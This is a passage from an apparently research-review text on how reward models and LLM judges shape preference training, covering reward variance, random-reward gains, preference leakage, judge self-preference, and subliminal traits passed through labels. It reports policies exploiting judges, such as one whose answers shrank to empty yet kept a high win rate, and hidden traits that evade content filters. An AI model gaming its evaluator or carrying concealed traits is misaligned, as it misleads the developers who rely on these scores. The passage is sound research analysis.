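Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy to the same prompt. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance. Reinforcement learning weights each answer by how far its reward is from the average, so training with the second reward model barely changes the policy.

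Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. In this example, the minimum time is about 12 times longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model is faster because it scores a single good answer much higher than everything else.

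They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM's scores standing in for true quality. One reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together but still in the same order. It was 100% accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that correctly ranked 59 to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs. Across six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built specifically to separate accuracy from variance. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where a flawed reward model's gains level off and may reverse.

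This helps explain the results from RewardBench 2. Picking the best of 16 answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that task. PPO also uses the size of the differences between their scores.

DPO also uses only the order of the scores, so the squeezed ArmoRM and the original would produce identical preference pairs, and the argument does not apply directly. Prompted judges have a related problem, because their scores vary from one attempt to the next. If a policy's answers all deserve nearly the same score, chance largely decides which are chosen and which are rejected.

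### The accuracy paradox

An earlier experiment seemed to show that too much accuracy is harmful. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three T5 language models to give long answers to factual questions. They varied the accuracy of the reward models by training them for between 2 and 5,730 steps. The language models performed best when trained with moderately accurate reward models, and the researchers suggest that the most accurate ones led to overfitting.

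The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The reward models that graded the finished policies were only 70 to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones under test, so their scores may not show which policy was better. The experiment also used small models and a single dataset. Reward variance explains only part of the pattern. For relevance, the most useful reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, as Razin and colleagues' theory suggests, but for factuality it gave less variable rewards.

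### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

A common reply is that these studies measure accuracy on answers unlike the ones a judge labels during training. A general test set contains text from many models, while a labelling judge mostly compares similar answers from one policy. Razin and colleagues measured accuracy on both kinds of answers for five reward models, which they trained on different mixtures of the policy's answers and UltraFeedback answers.

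| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

A developer who relied on UltraFeedback would pick the reward model in the last column, which is the least accurate on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. The reply is therefore right about these five reward models. But reward variance rises with accuracy on the policy's answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two made the difference.

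Even when accuracy is measured on the relevant answers, it may not distinguish between similar judges. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, agreement on the run's own best-against-worst pairs ended at 64.4% without judge training and 64.5% with it. But the policy's length-controlled win rate was four points lower without judge training.

### Rewards that contain no information

If a policy can learn from a judge that is wrong 40% of the time, an obvious control is a judge that is wrong half the time. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this by using RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

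A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so Shao and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from clipping, a limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training may therefore reinforce patterns that are already common in the model's answers. For example, Qwen2.5-Math reasoned by writing code without running it in 65% of its answers before training, and this share rose to over 90%.

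In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none. Much of the apparent gain also came from adapting to the prompt template, since the untrained model scored far better without one. When the researchers trained and tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

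Memorisation may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. They also argue that clipping provides no useful learning signal and mainly makes the model's answers less varied. The gains also depend on the training prompts. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math improves under random rewards when the prompts are maths problems, but with general chat prompts it improves little on MATH and gets worse on AMC, a set of competition problems.

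Shao and colleagues also saw gains from rewarding incorrect answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes these gains mainly to supposedly wrong labels that were in fact correct. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, a policy trained entirely on wrong labels scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels.

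### Adding random labels to a comparison

Most comparisons of judges use the untrained model as the baseline, so the judge gets credit for everything that training changes, including answer format and any habits that training amplifies. A better baseline is a policy trained on the same pairs with each winner chosen by coin flip. In theory, DPO on these random labels does not push the policy in any particular direction on average, but in a real run the policy may still change by memorising individual labels or making both answers less probable.

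Suppose a seed model scores 25, a policy trained on random labels scores 31, one trained on judge A's labels scores 35, and one trained on judge B's labels scores 33. Compared with random labels, judge A's labels add 4 points and judge B's add 2, so judge B provides half of judge A's benefit. Measured from the seed model, the gains are 10 and 8 points, which makes judge B's benefit look like 80% of judge A's.

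Malik and colleagues' flipped-preference reward models come close to such a control. One scored 21.9% on RewardBench 2, near the 25% expected from guessing, and training with it left the policy's score almost unchanged at 54.2. The six-point gain from ordinary reward models in that experiment therefore seems to come from their judgements. Shao and colleagues' results show why researchers cannot assume the same for a Qwen model on a maths benchmark.

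When each judge selects its own pairs from a pool of answers, the comparison needs two random controls. One chooses both the pairs and the winners at random. The other keeps the pairs a judge selected and randomises only the winners, which separates the value of the judge's verdicts from the effect of training on the pairs it picked. Both controls require extra training and testing, but no further calls to a judge.

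## When the training judge and the test judge share preferences

Comparing a policy with one trained on random labels shows how much the labelling judge's verdicts add to its win rate. But a second judge determines the win rate, and the two judges may share preferences. If both prefer confident openings and bulleted lists, training on the first judge's labels makes the policy use them more, which raises its win rate with the second. A higher win rate may then show only that the policy has learned the test judge's preferences.

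The two judges can overlap in three ways:

- One model does both jobs. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the pairs for Tan and colleagues' policy and then graded its writing.
- The two judges are related. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the test judge on AlpacaEval 2.
- Unrelated judges share a bias. PairRM probably favours long answers, and so does GPT-4 Turbo.

### Measuring preference leakage

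Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a test judge favours policies trained on data from a model related to the judge. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, rather than on preference labels. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other, and on AlpacaEval 2 the winner depended on which model was judging.

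| Test judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to model $i$'s student, and let $A_i=(W_{ii}+W_{ij})/2$ be that student's average over the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right).$$

In the example, the averages are 45.95% and 54.05%, and the score is 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here.

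The score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is biased. If both are equally biased towards their own students, GPT-4o's student would score about 46% with an unbiased judge, making it the weaker model. If only Gemini is biased, that student would score 55%, making it the stronger one. Three annotators compared answers to 100 of the questions, and Li and colleagues concluded from the annotators' votes that Gemini was the most biased judge and Llama the least.

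The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B as the student and later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average score over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Pair of models | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
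| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Leakage is therefore common but not universal, since two of the six pairs show almost none.

The effect also weakens when the models are less closely related. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the training answers and judged the test. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o's student, and to 2.8% when the judge was an older relative, such as GPT-3.5. But the score was still 19 to 22% when a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a new student, so a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model.

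### Labels leak less than answers

Another experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to self-improving alignment. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, sampled two answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o and Gemini each label the pairs. They then used DPO to train a separate policy on each judge's labels. The leakage score averaged only 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

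The AlpacaEval figure is too small to be conclusive, and the Arena-Hard figure is only about a quarter of the 28.7% from training on answers. This makes sense because a full answer shows the student how the judge writes, while a label only records which of two texts the judge prefers. So policies that write their own answers are less exposed than the main results suggest, although the experiment covers only one round of training.

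The risk is greater when the judge's model family also wrote the chosen answers, as in the offline stage of Apertus 1.5, where Qwen models wrote most of them. A Qwen test judge could then favour the policy because of what the policy learned from those answers as well as from the labels.

### What the judge responds to

The judges did not seem to recognise answers from their students, the models trained on their data. When asked which answers came from their students, they were right 30 to 53% of the time. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers do differ in detectable ways.

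Li and colleagues tested which features matter by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers before they were judged. Each rewrite neutralised one kind of feature while keeping the meaning.

| Rewriting | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Formatting neutralised | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style and formatting seem to account for a substantial part of the leakage, though the exact share is less certain because rewriting also gives every answer some of Qwen's style. This added style may be why changing only the wording removed a third of the leakage for GPT and Gemini. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, and larger on writing and programming, where the judge can reward style more.

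### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

A related concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones by others. It can bias labels when the judge compares its own answers with another model's, but it cannot when both answers come from the judge, as in ordinary self-judging. The judge may also favor answers from policies that have learned to write like it.

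Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write and judge news summaries. If two judges agreed about quality, the shares they gave to their own summaries would add up to 100%, but the total was higher for every pair. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose with recognition. This suggests that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it, though the researchers acknowledge that a correlation does not prove it.

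A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, coding and factual questions with known answers, using cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. On MATH-500 problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. This figure is high because the model's own solution was rarely the wrong one. When it was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

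For open-ended questions, where no answer key exists, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements that stand in for true quality. The result depends on how good those judgements are.

Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may also miss mistakes in anyone else's solution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. If a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, and another model's wrong answer 54% of the time, only the 6-point difference counts as self-preference.

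Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was larger for more capable judges. On AlpacaEval questions, it was about zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 4.9 points for the 7B version and 11.9 points for the 32B version.

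*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded two judges that gave most of their ratings as one of two adjacent scores. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, they found a self-preference of 0.003 points. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when told it was their own than when told it was another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Developers can avoid that effect by hiding authorship. The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary answers, where style may be the main thing a judge recognises.

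The strongest recent evidence for self-preference comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from doctors, and each of the eight then ranked all the anonymous answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect.

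Every judge ranked the same text, so the quality of the answer cannot explain the gap. A shared belief could explain it, because a belief that a drug is the right treatment leads a model both to recommend the drug and to rate that recommendation highly. This differs from favouring an answer for its authorship or style, but it makes benchmark scores just as misleading. A policy that learned the belief from the judge's labels would get an inflated score in the same way.

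Early studies probably overstated self-preference because they didn't separate it from the effects of answer quality and question difficulty. The later results still give developers reason not to let a capable model judge comparisons that include its own answers.

### High win rates from damaged policies

Oh and colleagues show that a test can mislead badly when the judge that labels the training preferences also runs the test. They trained small policies with online DPO and had the same judge compare each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. As a separate check, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven benchmarks with known answers.

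"Random" in *Random Is Hard to Beat* refers to choosing at random which pairs the judge labels. The labels are the judge's real verdicts. The alternative, active selection, picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection and did not consistently improve the win rate.

The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, to Skywork-Reward-V2 and GPT-5 models. Beaver is a reward model trained for safety. The table shows the results of training for harmlessness on randomly chosen pairs. It lists the win rate first, then the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points, both averaged over three runs.

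| Judge for training and testing | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 73.7%, −11.5 | 97.9%, −5.3 | 78.9%, −12.4 |
| Beaver | 86.3%, −1.3 | 60.2%, 0.0 | 54.9%, −9.6 |
| Skywork | 77.1%, +0.2 | 60.9%, +1.2 | 73.6%, +0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5%, +0.1 | 85.1%, +0.5 | 68.5%, +0.3 |

According to the paper, policies trained with DeBERTa often won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy fell by more than 10%. The averages do not show that both happened in the same runs. The reported mean and standard deviation for Llama imply that two runs won more than 90% of comparisons and the third only about 29%. The loss of accuracy also varied so much between runs that most of it probably occurred in a single one. If that was the run with the low win rate, DeBERTa's judgments did reflect the loss of accuracy.

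Qwen3 is a clearer case. When it judged helpfulness, the policies won 97.9% of comparisons but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, with little variation between runs. When DeBERTa judged helpfulness instead, the policies won 89 to 96% of comparisons and their accuracy rose slightly. A developer who saw only the win rates could not have told which policies had lost accuracy.

Beaver provides the most extreme example. During one Gemma run, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the policy's win rate with Beaver as the judge was above 70%. Beaver is a safety model and may have preferred empty answers because they cannot be harmful. Uninformative outputs have also had high win rates on public automatic benchmarks.

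Accuracy sometimes fell even with a stronger judge. With Skywork as the judge on general UltraFeedback prompts, average accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points for all three policies, again with large differences between runs. But the win rates were only 43 to 53%, so the problem was partly visible in the judge's own score. When GPT-5 models were the judges for both training and testing Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of prompts, the win rates were 53 to 58% and accuracy barely changed.

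Active selection did prevent some failures. For Gemma, it kept accuracy within half a point of the starting model with both DeBERTa and Beaver.

These results fit the usual pattern of reward over-optimization, which testing with the same judge can hide. They do not show how much of each win rate was undeserved. Measuring that would require independent judges to compare the same policies. The accuracy benchmarks cannot measure it because they test knowledge and common sense, not harmlessness.

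### Hidden traits in preference labels

A judge's influence may be invisible even to someone who reads the training pairs. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge could pass on a liking for an animal by choosing between lists of numbers. The policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, told that it loved cats, was the judge. Each list's score was

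$$\Delta s=\log p(\text{list}\mid\text{cat prompt})-\log p(\text{list}\mid\text{neutral prompt}).$$

The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. After DPO, the policy's preference for cats in multiple-choice questions was 5.5 points higher than in a control run. Swapping the chosen and rejected lists lowered it by 7.9 points. The effect was inconsistent across animals and weakest for pandas.

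The judge had more influence than the single bit per preference label that the paper describes, because choosing a best and a worst list out of five allows 20 possible pairs, or about 4.3 bits. The scoring formula also isolates the effect of the cat prompt, whereas an ordinary judge's verdict mixes any such trait with its other preferences.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) kept the judge's full score. Small models wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and the reward was the probability assigned to the text by a judge that favoured a particular animal. They compared pairs of runs whose judges favoured different animals. In 17 of 46 valid settings, the policy's preference showed a statistically significant shift towards its own judge's animal. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings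 the policy's sampled answers hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge and policy came from different model families.

Using judges from different model families may not always prevent shared preferences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that selects pairs from an existing preference dataset without changing their labels. The method scores each pair by how much a prompt describing some trait strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs for training. These pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them strengthened it more than DPO on a random subset did, and the effect carries over to other models.

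These experiments show that a judge or selecting model can pass on a trait, but not how often this matters in practice, because researchers gave it the trait on purpose. Still, a test judge with the same trait would be unlikely to mark it down, and a filter for suspicious content would find nothing to remove.

### A test judge from another family

The simplest precaution is to test with a model unrelated to the labelling judge. The leakage results suggest that this removes much of the advantage. But developers rarely disclose all their training data, so two models with different names may have learned from the same outputs. A judge from another family can also share the labelling judge's preference for length or formatting, and length control and style control correct only for the features they measure.

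An unrelated judge may also be inaccurate. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) compared DPO with a method that turns 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a model. Its main test judge was GLM-5.1, chosen because it was unrelated to the models that wrote the instructions and the answers. On pairs with known labels, GLM-5.1 was right 70% of the time for maths, 60% for factual humility and 65% for technical questions. The paper describes all three results as clearly above chance, but the 60% is 12 correct out of 20, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

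Telling the judge to be impartial does not seem to help. Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers from its students than answers from other models. The difference was 17.8 points with ordinary instructions and 18.3 with a warning against bias. Paraphrasing did not reduce the difference either, which is a reason for caution about the rewriting experiment. Estimating the bias on similar examples and subtracting it lowered the difference to 7.3 points, but this correction depends on how closely those examples match the test.

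### Several test judges

Using several judges shows how much a result depends on any one of them. Krishnan and colleagues used a Gemma model to write instructions from the preference pairs, then had both Gemma and GLM-5.1 compare the resulting answers with DPO's. Over seven datasets, the method's average win rate was 65% with Gemma and 69% with GLM, so the related judge did not give it a higher win rate overall. But on general helpfulness, the method lost to DPO with Gemma as the judge (29%) and beat it with GLM (58%), a disagreement that averaging over the judges would hide.

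Developers can also combine verdicts from different models, which Song describes as a way to average out the noise in individual judgements. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors because they share a preference for longer answers, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong verdicts look more reliable.

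A better use of two judges is to train one policy on each judge's labels and have both judges compare the policies, as in the leakage experiments. If one policy is better, both judges should prefer it, whereas leakage makes each judge prefer the policy trained on its own labels. This design still cannot detect a preference that both judges share, because both policies learn it.

### People and checkable answers

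Human evaluation removes the direct link between the labelling judge and the test. But people also tend to prefer longer answers, and they may miss errors in technical answers that sound confident. Human comparisons are also usually small, like the blind check in the Self-Rewarding experiments, so a modest advantage from better labels could easily go undetected.

Agreement between human annotators does not by itself validate a model judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well judges compare AI agents' work. Three models scored the agents' attempts, none of which they had produced themselves. Two people then compared a sample of 291 pairs and agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 to 0.86. This figure does not measure how often they agreed with the models.

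Tests with checkable answers depend least on anyone's taste. A program that checks a number against the correct one gives no credit for headings or a friendly tone. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, such tests revealed damage that did not show in the judge's win rate. However, a model may have memorised the questions, as Qwen2.5-Math had with many of the problems in MATH-500. These tests also leave out much of what preference training is meant to improve, so a policy whose explanations are almost unreadable can get the same maths score as one that explains its solutions clearly.
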